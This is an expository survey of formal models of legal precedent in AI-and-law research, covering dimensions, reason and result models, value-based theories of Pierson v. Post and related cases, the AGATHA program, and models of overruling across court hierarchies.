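Following Horty, Prakken defines a dimension as a set of values with two opposite orderings, one for each side. For example, a duration of 24 months favors a change of fiscal domicile more than 12 months does, and favors no change less. Every case must have a value on every dimension, which Prakken acknowledges is a limitation.

Let X(d) be a precedent's value on dimension d, and F(d) the focus case's value. The precedent forces the focus case for its winner s if

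X(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every dimension d,

where ≤ₛ means "is at most as favorable to s as". In other words, the focus case must be at least as good for the winner as the precedent on every dimension. When every feature has only two values, this gives the same results as the factor version. The definition also suits datasets with numerical features.

Suppose a court found a change of domicile for a taxpayer who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 percent of their income there. This precedent forces "change" for anyone with at least 30 months and at least 60 percent. A new taxpayer has spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 percent of their income there. The higher income share favors change more strongly than in the precedent, but the stay is shorter, so the precedent doesn't force the outcome. If it is the only precedent, the case is open. The same is true for someone who spent 29 months abroad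 and earned all their income there.

### Why the first reason model collapsed

A court's reasons should help with such cases, for example if the court in the precedent had explained that 12 months abroad was enough. In Horty's first reason model for dimensions, a reason is a set of thresholds that the facts meet, such as "at least 12 months", with at most one threshold per dimension. As with factors, two opposite decisions contradict each other when the facts of each satisfy the other's reason.

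A court that wants to find "no change" for the new taxpayer can give the reason "at most 24 months abroad". The new taxpayer's stay satisfies the precedent's reason, but the precedent's 30-month stay doesn't satisfy the new reason. The two decisions are therefore consistent, and the court may ignore the earlier ruling that 12 months was enough.

Chroust (2025) proves in detail, in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, that this escape is always available when the result model leaves a choice. If no precedent forces "change" in the result model, the new case is weaker for change than each "change" precedent on at least one dimension. The court picks one such dimension for each precedent and cites the new case's values on those dimensions as its reason for "no change". None of those precedents satisfies that reason, so no contradiction arises. Conversely, the reason model forces everything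 the result model forces. The two models therefore force the same outcomes, and the reasons courts state make no difference. Horty discovered this collapse and describes it as a surprise in *Modifying the reason model* (2020).

The collapse happens because a dimension links the two sides' reasons. In the factor version, a plaintiff who was not deceived has one fewer reason, but the defendant doesn't gain one. On the duration dimension, shortening the stay weakens the case for change and also gives the court a new reason for "no change". Broughton (2025) gives this explanation in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*. Negative factors, which treat the absence of one side's factor as a reason for the other side, have the same effect.

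Horty's simplest example uses duration alone. One court finds a change after 36 months because the stay was longer than a year. A later court refuses to find one after 18 months because the stay was shorter than two years. The first model allows this as long as the 36-month stay would still meet the later court's standard. Rigoni finds the result counterintuitive, since the first court had said that a year was enough. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe the disagreement as one over whether the stated reason is ratio, as Rigoni treats it, or obiter, as Horty does. Rigoni's position is stronger, because the reason model was meant to make reasons binding.

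Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the facts of a decision more force than its reason. After the first decision, a stay of 36 months or more conclusively establishes a change, while a stay of between 12 and 36 months creates only a presumption. If a later court applies a two-year standard and finds no change after 18 months, stays shorter than 18 months conclusively fail to establish a change, and the presumption of change begins at 24 months.

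### Horty's revision

Horty's revised model derives more rankings from each decision. A court that finds "at least 12 months" sufficient for a change of fiscal domicile also ranks that reason above the opposing reason "at most 12 months" and above any weaker version of it, such as "at most 24 months". The 24-month version is weaker because every stay of at most 12 months is also a stay of at most 24.

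This prevents the later court from refusing to find a change at 18 months. If it refused on the ground that the taxpayer was away for "at most 24 months", it would rank that reason above "at least 12 months", which also holds in the case. The earlier decision now implies the reverse ranking. Any other limit that an 18-month stay satisfies would cause the same contradiction, so the court must find a change. The result model would let the court decide either way, so the two models no longer give the same result.

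With two dimensions, the revision leaves a gap, at least as Chroust states it. If the precedent's reason was "at least 12 months", a court can still refuse to find a change for the taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent, on the ground that the stay was at most 24 months *and* the income share was at most 75 percent. Reversing the precedent's reason gives a limit on months only, which implies nothing about income, so the combined reason isn't among those that the precedent outranks. The court thus avoids the constraint by adding income share, even though the new taxpayer's case for change is stronger than the precedent on that dimension.

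### Complete rules

Prakken describes a simpler way to take the court's reason into account. The court states a complete rule, which sets a threshold for every dimension, none more demanding than the facts before it. The precedent forces its outcome whenever a new case meets all the thresholds. If the court in the precedent ruled that 12 months was enough for someone who earned 60 percent of their income abroad, a court must find "change" for the new taxpayer, who has 24 months and 75 percent. If the thresholds repeat the facts of the precedent, this model gives the same results as the result model.

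Courts still have to choose their thresholds consistently. Suppose a second precedent establishes "no change" for stays of up to 8 months with up to 60 percent of income. A later case involves a stay of 15 months and 60 percent of income. The court must find a change, but it can't rule that 7 months would have been enough at that share, because the two rules would then force opposite outcomes for someone with 8 months and 60 percent.

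### Switching points

A court that says 12 months is enough may not mention income. To handle such incomplete rules, we need to know which side, if either, the omitted features favored. In *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (2018), Rigoni uses switching points, where a dimension stops favoring one side. A switching point may be a range of values that favor neither side. Values outside it become factors, and more extreme values give stronger reasons for the same side.

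Prakken illustrates this with invented figures. A stay abroad of 18 months or more favors change, and one of 6 months or less favors no change. Earning 60 percent or more of one's income abroad favors change, and earning 30 percent or less there favors no change. Giving up one's house favors change, and keeping it favors no change. Suppose a taxpayer kept their house, spent 30 months abroad and earned 75 percent of their income there, and the court found a change because 24 months abroad was enough. The next taxpayer also kept their house, but spent 27 months abroad and earned 50 percent of their income there.

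The result model leaves this case open, since both figures are lower than in the precedent. With switching points, the precedent forces "change" because the stay exceeds 24 months, the income share is neutral, and the court has already held that such a stay outweighs keeping the house. If the new taxpayer had earned only 25 percent abroad, that would be a new factor for "no change", and the case would be open.

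Prakken objects that analysts often can't tell where the switching points are. In the original precedent, with 30 months and 60 percent, the court may have counted 60 percent in favor of change, or it may have found a change because the long stay outweighed an income share that counted against it. The outcome fits both readings. The switching points may also vary with context. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that a British citizen might need a longer absence than a foreigner who had been working in Britain. Rulings can move the points too. In Prakken's figures 12 months is neutral, but it can hardly stay neutral once a court holds that 12 months is enough for change.

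Prakken's alternative assumes only that more months and more foreign income favor a change of fiscal domicile, which is uncontroversial. Under it, a precedent forces its outcome if the new case meets every threshold in the court's rule, and dimensions outside the rule don't count. The table compares the models on the original precedent, which had 30 months and 60 percent foreign income.

| New case | Result model | Rule: 12 months and 60% | Rule: 12 months |
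|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, 60% | Change | Change | Change |
| 24 months, 75% | Open | Change | Change |
| 24 months, 50% | Open | Open | Change |
| 10 months, 90% | Open | Open | Open |

In the third row, a court might reasonably want to treat the lower income share as an exception, but it can't under the shorter rule. Prakken considers letting courts distinguish a precedent whenever the new case is weaker on a dimension outside the rule, but this would make every rule complete. If any value outside the rule could justify an exception, even a share of 75 percent would let a court avoid the precedent. As a compromise, Prakken suggests letting analysts mark which side a value favors when they know it, without requiring them to.

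### When a longer stay makes up for something missing

Suppose one taxpayer gave up their house and spent 12 months abroad, while another kept theirs and spent 20 months abroad. As Bench-Capon shows, assuming that an added factor always strengthens a side's case doesn't settle which taxpayer has the stronger case for change. Giving up the house strengthens the first taxpayer's case, but the shorter stay may weaken it more. If both had been away equally long, the first would clearly have the stronger case.

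Only precedents, not general knowledge about the two features, can determine how long a stay abroad makes up for keeping a house. A long enough stay might establish a change regardless of the other facts, or a stay of under a year might never be enough. Suppose courts have found a change for someone who gave up their house and left for 12 months, and no change for someone who kept theirs and left for 12 months. Under the result model, neither decision forces a result for the taxpayer who kept their house and left for 20 months. If a court then found a change, its decision would show that the extra eight months can make up for keeping the house, at least when no other fact is less favorable to a change.

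Bench-Capon and Atkinson picture such trade-offs as a line on a graph of absence against income, with "change" on one side and "no change" on the other. In their illustration, nobody changes domicile in under 12 months, and everybody needs to earn at least 25 percent of their income abroad. Between 12 and 30 months, a longer absence lowers the share of income a taxpayer needs from abroad, quickly at first and then more slowly. The line would decide every case, but a handful of precedents can't fix its position, because many different lines would separate the "change" cases from the "no change" cases.

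In later work (2023), Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that models of constraint don't need dimensions. On this view, dimensions organize the facts and help determine which factors a case contains, but precedents bind through factors alone. This keeps the model simple. But someone describing the taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent must decide whether the absence was sufficient before applying the model, and that may be what the parties dispute.

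## Pierson v. Post and the wild animal cases: bringing in values

The models so far record that a court ranked one set of reasons above another, but not why. Researchers who want an explanation usually start from three old disputes about hunting and fishing.

### The fox, the ducks and the fish

In Pierson v. Post (New York, 1805), Post was chasing a fox with horse and hounds across open land that nobody owned. Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and eventually lost, because he had never gained possession of the fox.

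In Keeble v. Hickeringill (England, 1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond with decoys, shooting them and selling them. Hickeringill maliciously fired guns from his own land to scare the ducks away. Keeble won, although he had not caught the ducks either.

Young v. Hitchens, also an English case, was between two commercial fishermen. Young had spread a net about half a mile long and had almost closed it when Hitchens sped through the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. Hitchens won.

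Don Berman and Carole Hafner introduced these cases to AI and law research in 1993. They treated the fish case as undecided and argued it in HYPO's three steps, using the other two as precedents. Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* (2002) retells the argument. Hitchens cites the fox case because Young, like Post, had not caught the animal. Young replies that he, unlike Post, was earning a living, and that Keeble won without having caught the ducks. Hitchens then distinguishes the duck case by pointing out that Keeble owned the pond, while Young did not own the water, and that Hitchens was competing for the fish rather than acting out of malice.

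The argument stops there, and the precedents permit either outcome. Horty's models also leave the case open, because Young's livelihood distinguishes it from the fox case and Hitchens's livelihood distinguishes it from the duck case, even if the reason in the duck case was Keeble's livelihood alone. Bench-Capon gets the same result from Prakken and Sartor's rules and priorities, since a decision for either fisherman leaves the ordering free of cycles.

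Berman and Hafner argued that factors cannot settle the matter because they leave out the purposes the judges mentioned in their opinions. The court in the fox case wanted certainty, and feared that giving rights to anyone who merely chased an animal would cause endless quarrels. The court in the duck case wanted to encourage people who supply the market with food. In the fish case, the same fish reach the market whoever catches them, so encouraging supply favors neither side. The need for certainty then decides the case for Hitchens, as it did for Pierson.

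### From factors to values

Bench-Capon and Sartor turned this argument into a formal model in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003). A value is a social purpose that the law should serve. Each factor favors one side because deciding for that side when the factor is present promotes some value.

| Factor | Side it favors | Value | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
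| Not caught: the plaintiff did not possess the animals | Defendant | Less litigation | Fox, ducks, fish |
| Plaintiff's livelihood | Plaintiff | Productivity | Ducks, fish |
| Plaintiff's land | Plaintiff | Property | Ducks |
| Defendant's livelihood | Defendant | Productivity | Fish |

As in Prakken and Sartor's model, a rule says that one side wins if certain factors in its favor are present. Write val(r) for the set of values that the factors in rule r promote. The two kinds of preference are then linked:

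r₁ is preferred to r₂ if and only if val(r₁) is preferred to val(r₂).

A decision that ranks one rule above another therefore also ranks their values.

This lets a decision rank factors that no court has compared. Suppose we add a factor for hunters who protect farmers' livestock, and link it to productivity. If a court has ranked productivity above less litigation because of a plaintiff's livelihood, the new factor also outranks "not caught", which is linked to less litigation. Horty's priority ordering on reasons doesn't support this inference. The inference assumes that it doesn't matter how strongly each factor promotes the value, as Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge. Bench-Capon later objected to the same kind of assumption in hierarchical constraint.

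A theory in this model has five parts: cases, factors with their sides and values, rules, preferences between rules, and preferences between sets of values. It starts empty, and each party adds to it using a fixed set of steps. A party can include a case or a factor, combine rules for the same side, drop a condition from a rule, or derive a preference from a decided case. A party can also simply assert a preference, which Bench-Capon and Sartor call arbitrary.

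A theory explains a case if one of its rules gives the right outcome and no other applicable rule defeats it. As in Prakken and Sartor's system, two opposing rules defeat each other if neither has priority, and the theory then does not explain the case.

### Three theories of the fish case

Young, the plaintiff, can build a theory as follows:

1. He includes all three cases, with himself as the winner of the fish case.
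2. He includes two factors, "not caught" and "plaintiff's livelihood". Each brings a rule that the side it favors wins.
3. Both rules apply to the duck case, which the plaintiff won. The theory therefore prefers the livelihood rule, and ranks productivity above less litigation.

Both rules also apply to the fish case, so under the theory Young should win. The theory explains the two precedents without an arbitrary preference, but the court found for Hitchens.

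Hitchens can respond by adding the factor that Young left out, "defendant's livelihood". He combines it with "not caught" in a single rule that promotes both productivity and less litigation, while Young's rule promotes only productivity. If Hitchens ranks the two values together above productivity alone, he wins the fish case, and the theory still explains the other two cases. Bench-Capon and Sartor take this to be the theory that Berman and Hafner attributed to the judges.

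Hitchens can also use a rival theory based on the plaintiff's land instead of the defendant's livelihood. On this theory, Keeble won because he was earning a living *and* was on his own land, so the duck case no longer helps Young, who was not. But this only removes Young's argument. To win, Hitchens must also assert that less litigation outranks productivity.

| | Competition theory | Land theory |
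|---|---|---|
| Third factor | Defendant's livelihood | Plaintiff's land |
| Preference from the duck case | Productivity > less litigation | Productivity and property > less litigation |
| Preference Hitchens asserts | Productivity and less litigation > productivity | Less litigation > productivity |

Bench-Capon and Sartor compare theories by how many cases they explain, whether their preferences are consistent, and how few factors they need. Hitchens's two theories tie on these criteria, since each explains all three outcomes, has consistent preferences, and uses three factors.

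The choice depends on a further criterion, that a theory should need few arbitrary preferences. Each theory needs one such preference, but the competition theory's is easier to accept because, if both values are good, promoting both should be better than promoting only one. Bench-Capon and Sartor find this reasonable in many contexts but don't make it a general law, since two values may interfere with each other. The land theory's preference has no comparable support.

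So even the better theory doesn't show that the precedents forced a win for Hitchens. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that judges without a precedent must express a preference themselves, and that values help them justify that preference.

### Does the land matter?

A simpler theory can decide more cases, but it can also be easier to challenge. Suppose a new plaintiff hunts ducks for a living, as Keeble did, but on common land. Under the competition theory, the plaintiff wins. If we instead explain Keeble's case by his livelihood and his land together, the new case is open. An opponent of the simpler theory can raise the land as a factor it leaves out. In Horty's terms, this is the choice between a shorter and a longer reason for the same decision.

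The opinions don't settle why Keeble won the duck case. Bench-Capon reads the decision as depending on Keeble's livelihood. But almost a century later, the court in the fox case distinguished it partly because the ducks were in Keeble's own pond and therefore in his possession.

Bench-Capon tests the point with an invented case in which a professional hunter kills ducks on someone else's pond and sends them to market, and the pond's owner sues. If owning the pond counts as much as possessing the ducks, the owner should win. Otherwise, the hunter should. Both answers fit the three real cases, because the losing party never owned the land.

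Prakken's *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) also compares precedents by their values, and it proposes a general way to compare sets of values. As Bench-Capon and Sartor describe it, set A is better than set B if, for every value found only in B, A has a more important value that B lacks. If property ranks above productivity and productivity above less litigation, property alone outranks the other two together, so the pond's owner wins. Bench-Capon and Sartor think this result is right for poaching, but they suspect that several lesser values can sometimes outweigh a greater one.

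### AGATHA: building theories by program

AGATHA (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) automates the construction of these theories by having two players, one for each party, take turns citing and distinguishing precedents. Each move changes the theory, and the program keeps the new theory only if the player who moved would win the current case under it.

Starting from the fish case, AGATHA generated ten theories, of which only six are distinct in their rules and preferences. They include the plaintiff's theory, both of Hitchens's theories, and an unfinished version of the land theory that lacks the assertion that less litigation outranks productivity. By Bench-Capon and Sartor's definition, this unfinished version doesn't explain the fish case, because the rules for "not caught" and "plaintiff's livelihood" defeat each other, but AGATHA counts it as a win for Hitchens. The program runs each theory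 as executable code, in which the "not caught" rule can still produce an outcome.

Chorley and Bench-Capon then applied AGATHA to 33 trade secret cases. The number of possible theories grows quickly, and just eight precedents produced 2,855. They therefore made the program search selectively, using a score that is higher for simple theories that explain many cases. The best theories explained 31 of the 33 cases.

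That result measures how well a theory fits cases the program could use while building it, not how well it would predict new ones. Chorley and Bench-Capon also added a factor to one precedent and chose the weights in the score based on their effects. They warn that a long exchange of moves may produce a theory that fits the cited cases too closely. In one run, AGATHA started from the Mason case, the dispute about the bartender's cocktail, and found a theory that explained 31 cases. The defendant won that exchange, although the plaintiff won the real lawsuit.

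### Why one judge sided with the fox hunter

The table of factors lists only one for the fox case, and it favors Pierson. Yet one judge, Livingston, dissented in favor of Post, so the factors must leave out something that mattered to him.

In *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon reconstruct the disagreement by treating a judgment as an action that someone must justify. In their basic argument scheme, we should perform an action in certain circumstances because its results will achieve a goal that promotes a value. An opponent can dispute the circumstances or the results, deny that the goal promotes the value, or deny that the value should count.

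They put these arguments into a value-based argumentation framework, in which arguments can have values attached and the audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

Livingston argued that hunting reduces the number of foxes, which harm farmers. He argued that people would stop hunting if anyone could snatch the fox at the last moment, so a chase almost certain to succeed should establish ownership. In the reconstruction, Livingston ranks public benefit above less litigation. Tompkins, who wrote for the majority, doesn't accept public benefit as a value for the court to promote. He wants clear law, under which pursuit alone gives no ownership.

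Atkinson and Bench-Capon add two later points of view. One represents the novelist Anthony Trollope, who supported hunting but recognized that hunters preserve foxes for their sport. On this view, hunting doesn't protect farmers, but Post should still win because Pierson acted maliciously. The other, which favors Pierson, represents Tony Banks, a British politician who opposed hunting as cruel.

Livingston and Trollope thus reach the same outcome although they disagree about whether hunting reduces the number of foxes. The 2003 model cannot represent that dispute because it fixes the link between a factor and its value before the parties start to argue. The newer model accounts for almost every part of the two opinions. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon took the judges' beliefs and values from those same opinions, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

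### A baseball that two people owned

Popov v. Hayashi (2002) gave researchers a modern case about interrupted capture. Barry Bonds hit his 73rd home run of the 2001 season into the stands in San Francisco. Alex Popov got his glove on the ball, but a crowd brought him down and he lost it. Patrick Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, picked it up.

In the decision extracted in Wikileague's *Popov v Hayashi* (2002), Judge Kevin McCarthy found that Popov never fully possessed the ball because he had not proved that he would have kept control of it. But Popov had taken significant steps toward possession before others unlawfully interrupted him, and this gave him a legal interest in the ball. UPI (2002) reported that McCarthy called the two men's claims "of equal quality". He ordered them to sell the ball and divide the proceeds equally.

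Bench-Capon's *Representing Popov v Hayashi with Dimensions and Factors* applies several approaches to the case, including theory construction and argumentation schemes. A dimension can place Popov between chasing the ball and catching it, whereas a yes-or-no factor for possession would treat him like someone who never touched it. Bench-Capon and Sartor had already suggested such a dimension for hunters, which runs from no contact with the animal to seeing, starting, wounding, mortally wounding and finally capturing it.

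The outcome, an equal split, is harder to represent because the 2003 model, like Horty's, only allows one side to win. We could add a split as a third outcome that is better for the plaintiff than losing but worse than winning. A fortiori reasoning would then give a plaintiff with a stronger claim than Popov's at least half.

### What a few shared cases can test

Everyone who modeled the wild animal cases already knew who had won, and could choose factors, values and preferences to match. The same steps can just as easily build a theory with the opposite result, in which Young wins. With only three outcomes to explain, many different theories will succeed. Bench-Capon says that the choice of factors greatly affects the outcome a model predicts. His 2002 analysis uses five factors, and the 2003 model drops the one for open land. Explaining all three cases is therefore almost no evidence that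 a theory would decide a fourth correctly.

The cases are more useful for comparing models, because they are small enough that readers can work through them by hand and see where two models disagree and why. For example, the unfinished land theory is so short that we can see where AGATHA departs from the definition it was meant to implement. The same discrepancy could easily go unnoticed in a theory with dozens of rules.

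Researchers have also used Berman and Hafner's work to study how case law develops. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) applies a formal classification of hard cases to it and shows that how hard a decision is can change over time. *Accommodating Change* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) considers how theories can adapt as society's values change. It matters little that the outcomes of the cases are already well known, because these studies examine how a model behaves when cases or values change, not how often it predicts the outcome correctly.

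## Product liability and conflicting courts: overruling and change over time

Product liability law has a long enough sequence of cases to show courts abandoning a rule, which the few wild animal cases cannot show. Under the old rule, someone injured by a badly made product could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with, a requirement called privity. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of a car he had bought from a dealer. The legal scholar Edward Levi traced the cases leading to that decision in a 1948 essay. Henderson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Describing the Development of Case Law*, restate a simplified selection of Levi's cases as a series of changing rules.

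### From a gun to a car

New York's privity rule came from Winterbottom v. Wright, an 1842 English decision about a horse-drawn carriage. According to the Australian legal journal Hearsay, New York courts already made an exception for "inherently dangerous" products. Levi's English and American cases show how this exception developed.

| Case | Cause of the injury | Defendant liable? | What changed |
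|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon v. Bell | A gun that a young servant played with | Yes | New factor: the thing was dangerous |
| Langridge v. Levy | A defective gun that the seller had called safe | Yes | New reason: the seller's false statement |
| Longmeid v. Holliday | A defective lamp that exploded | No | Narrower factor: dangerous "in itself" |
| George v. Skivington | Toxic shampoo | Yes | Same rule, which now also explains Langridge |
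| Cadillac v. Johnson | A faulty car that overturned | No | Nothing |
| MacPherson v. Buick | A faulty car that overturned | Yes | Wider factor, new balance of values, Cadillac abandoned |

The reason model permits the decision in Dixon, because danger was a new factor that distinguished the case from earlier ones. The court in Langridge could have relied on danger too, but it relied on the seller's lie because it feared that otherwise anyone hurt by a dangerous article could sue the seller, no matter who had since acquired the article. Henderson and Bench-Capon later reclassify Langridge as a case about a thing dangerous in itself, since it also involved a gun. This keeps the outcome but replaces the reason. Mullins's restrictive reinterpretation is milder, because it only adds factors to the old reason.

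Longmeid is hard to represent in any model with a fixed list of factors. The lamp was dangerous, like the gun in Dixon, but the lamp's seller won. If "dangerous" is a single factor, the two decisions contradict each other. The court avoided this by separating things that are dangerous in themselves from things that are dangerous only when defective. The two cases are consistent in the reason model only if an analyst splits the factor in the same way. Applying the new distinction also took judgment. The court in George held that the toxic shampoo was dangerous in itself, although well-made shampoo is harmless.

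In MacPherson, a wheel was defective, and there was evidence that Buick could have discovered the defect by a reasonable inspection. The court asked whether a product was reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made, and held that a car met that test. The manufacturer in Cadillac had won on very similar facts. Henderson and Bench-Capon therefore treat Cadillac as no longer active. Its facts fall under the new rule but its outcome contradicts it, so the case can't serve as an example of the rule or mark its limits. Strictly speaking, the New York court didn't overrule Cadillac, which came from a federal court that had no authority over it.

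Henderson and Bench-Capon see the sequence of cases as a search for the right balance between manufacturers and injured third parties. In their account, Dixon moved the law toward the injured, Longmeid moved it back too far, and MacPherson corrected it. But almost any series of decisions that alternates between two sides could be described this way in hindsight.

*A Revisionist History of Products Liability* questions the traditional story that MacPherson ended the privity requirement and created modern products liability law. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Van Detta (2026) finds that New York's intermediate appeal courts hindered the law's development after MacPherson about as often as they helped it.

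### How rules wear out

Levi called the law a "moving classification system" in which courts create a rule, refine it, and replace it when it breaks down. Henderson and Bench-Capon match each stage with a typical kind of argument. While a rule is new, lawyers argue about where its boundary lies. Once the boundary is clear, they argue for exceptions, often by warning that too many or too few people would otherwise qualify. When the exceptions become unmanageable, someone proposes a simpler rule that covers most of the old outcomes.

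Earlier researchers had treated change as a learning problem. As Henderson and Bench-Capon recount, in 1986 Rissland and a colleague presented cases one at a time to a learning algorithm called candidate elimination, which keeps every rule that fits all the examples so far. If the descriptions of Cadillac and MacPherson are the same, no rule fits both, so the algorithm has no rules left. Rissland later worked on detecting when a legal concept had changed. Henderson and Bench-Capon see a similar weakness in programs that predict decisions from past cases, since these assume that future courts will decide as past courts did.

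A rule's effect can even change without a new decision. Henderson and Bench-Capon invent a British welfare benefit for people who are not expected to work. In 2014, a 17-year-old applies, and the court must choose between paying all minors and paying only people below the school leaving age. If it chooses the school leaving age, the claimant loses. Once the government raises that age, another 17-year-old wins under the same rule. No court has overruled the precedent, but its facts now satisfy a factor they didn't satisfy before.

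The United States Supreme Court's decisions on car searches show a shift in values within a single court. Police normally need a warrant to open someone's luggage. But they may search a car without one if they have probable cause, good grounds to believe that it contains contraband. In Arkansas v. Sanders (1979), police had grounds to suspect a suitcase, stopped the taxi carrying it and opened it without a warrant. The Court excluded the evidence. In United States v. Ross (1982), the Court allowed the search of a paper bag because the police had grounds to search the entire car.

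The reason model can accommodate both decisions, since Ross had a new factor favoring the police. But in California v. Acevedo (1991), the police again had grounds to suspect only a bag, and the Court allowed the search. It now ranked law enforcement above privacy on facts where it had previously ranked privacy higher. Henderson and Bench-Capon note that the Court's membership had changed, with Republican presidents making all the recent appointments. They can describe the shift, but their model can't determine whether a court ought to make it.

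### Why the reason model cannot overrule

In the reason model, a court's decision can add rankings to the case base but never remove any. This is enough to fill gaps and distinguish precedents. A chapter by Heng Zheng in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of growth in a related model. In that model, an argument is "coherent" if some precedent contains both its premises and its conclusion. Before the court decided Mason, the dispute over the bartender's cocktail, no precedent combined all its factors with a win for the plaintiff, so the decision made the argument from those factors to that outcome coherent.

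MacPherson, by contrast, conflicts with Cadillac. Suppose the only factors are that the product was dangerous if defective, which favors the injured person, and that there was no contract, which favors the manufacturer. The missing contract outweighs the danger in Cadillac, but the reverse is true in MacPherson. If Cadillac is in the case base, the model rules out the decision in MacPherson. If we add MacPherson anyway, the case base becomes inconsistent, and later courts can no longer use Horty's definition for guidance.

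We could delete Cadillac by hand, but the model doesn't specify who may do this. We also can't use the model to tell a change in the law from a mistaken decision, because the facts and outcomes look the same either way. To tell them apart, we need to know which courts decided the cases and when.

### Vertical and horizontal precedent

Lawyers call a court's duty to follow its own decisions horizontal precedent and its duty to follow a higher court's decisions vertical precedent. Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020) is mainly about horizontal precedent. The two duties can differ in strength. *The Circumstances of Change* describes how courts began to identify when they could depart from their own mistaken precedents, but were careful not to suggest that lower courts could do the same.

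Gabriel Broughton built this difference into a formal model in 2019. According to *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), the vertical constraint is much tighter than the horizontal one and uses a "strict" model, in which a precedent applies whenever its reason does. Alexander would read all precedents this way, but Broughton does so only for those of higher courts. For example, if a higher court decided c1, a lower court can't distinguish it on the ground that the product in the new case can be reverse-engineered.

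This is tighter than the usual doctrine, which lets lower courts distinguish precedents too. If a New York appeal court later refused to apply MacPherson because of some new factor, it distinguished the decision lawfully under the reason model but disobeyed it under the strict model.

Broughton's model also has trouble when a lower court disobeys a higher one. If any case in the case base violated the vertical constraint, the model no longer forces an outcome in a new case. A single act of disobedience by a lower court could therefore stop every precedent from binding.

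### Adding courts and dates

Di Florio and colleagues handle such violations by filtering precedents. They attach a court and a date to each case, and they record which courts rank above which and whose decisions bind whom. For a new case, the model then works through these steps:

1. Find the earlier cases that apply, for example by the a fortiori test of the result model.
2. Keep those from courts whose decisions bind the present court.
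3. Remove those that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
4. Remove the present court's own decisions that it made per incuriam, meaning in ignorance of binding authority.
5. Of those left, follow the most recent decision of the highest court.

In their 2025 paper, Di Florio and colleagues give an example of a clash between trade secret cases:

- **Case A**, which the plaintiff won: measures, reverse-engineerable, disclosed.
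- **Case B**, which the defendant won: deceived, measures, reverse-engineerable.
- **Case C**, still undecided: deceived, measures, reverse-engineerable, disclosed.

On the facts alone, Cases A and B force opposite outcomes in Case C. Case C has everything that helped the plaintiff in Case A, plus deception, and everything that helped the defendant in Case B, plus disclosure. Suppose English courts decided Case A in 2012 and Case B in 2020. The table shows who must win Case C, depending on the courts involved.

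| Court in Case A (2012) | Court in Case B (2020) | Court deciding Case C | Winner of Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | High Court | Defendant |
| Supreme Court | Court of Appeal | High Court | Plaintiff |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | High Court | Defendant |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Plaintiff |

If the Supreme Court decided Case B, it overruled Case A, so the defendant wins Case C. If the Supreme Court decided Case A instead, the Court of Appeal had no power to depart from it in Case B. The High Court must therefore follow Case A, even though Case B is more recent.

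When the Court of Appeal decided both Case A and Case B, the result in Case C depends on which court hears it. The Court of Appeal is bound by its own decisions, so it decided Case B per incuriam and may disregard that mistake and follow Case A. The High Court may not disregard a higher court's mistake, so both cases bind it, and it must follow the later one, Case B. The defendant therefore wins Case C in the High Court and should lose on appeal.

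This result is odd but has some support in English law. In Cassell v. Broome, the House of Lords, then the highest court, told the Court of Appeal that it could not disregard a House of Lords decision as per incuriam. In the model, per incuriam decisions lose their force for the court that made them but still bind the courts below, so it isn't quite right to think of them as void.

Di Florio and colleagues prove that when two precedents force opposite outcomes in a new case, a mistake is always involved, provided that cases apply a fortiori and no two have the same date. The earlier precedent also applied to the later case, so the later court either overruled it, in which case it no longer binds, or decided against binding authority. If courts issue opposite decisions in the same week, before either could read the other's reasons, the model can treat the decisions as simultaneous and may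 permit both outcomes.

The 2025 paper also corrects how the two exceptions interact. If a court overrules a precedent but ignores a higher court's binding decision in doing so, the precedent counts as overruled under the 2024 definition but not under the newer one. Conversely, a court that contradicts a precedent doesn't act per incuriam if another court had already validly overruled that precedent. Determining whether one case still binds may therefore require checking a chain of others.

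### When should a court overrule?

These models determine whether a court had the power to overrule, but not whether it had good reason to. The 2024 version treats the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions except in cases with a special mark. The mark could mean, for example, that the court sat in a larger panel than usual, as it does when it departs from its own precedents. But someone has to add the mark to each case. The 2025 version drops the mark and treats the Supreme Court as never bound by itself. Any later decision that goes the other way then counts as overruling, even if the judges overlooked the earlier case.

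Both versions also treat overruling as all or nothing. In practice, a higher court may undermine a precedent without overruling it, and US federal appeal courts disagree about what a panel of judges should do then. The binding relation is also too crude to capture England's High Court, which may be bound by its own decisions only when it hears appeals.

Applying the formal models to real case law requires accurate records of what courts have overruled, and these are hard to extract automatically from old judgments. A missed overruling can reverse a forced outcome, as the trade secret example shows. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested language models on identifying overruling relationships, and the best reached only about 80 percent accuracy. On decisions from 1810 to 1881, Qwen3 and Gemini-Flash-Lite found none. Newer language models may well do better.

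Bench-Capon and Henderson, in *A Dialogical Model of Case Law Dynamics*, come closer to the question of when to overrule. They model each new case as a three-step argument, like HYPO's. One side applies the current rule. The other proposes a change, such as an exception that would promote some value, and the first side objects. The strongest objection is a precedent in which a court has already refused the exception. This objection should normally succeed, but Bench-Capon and Henderson list three grounds for disregarding the precedent: it is so old that it no longer reflects society's ideas, it conflicts with other precedents, or a value has emerged that the earlier court did not consider.

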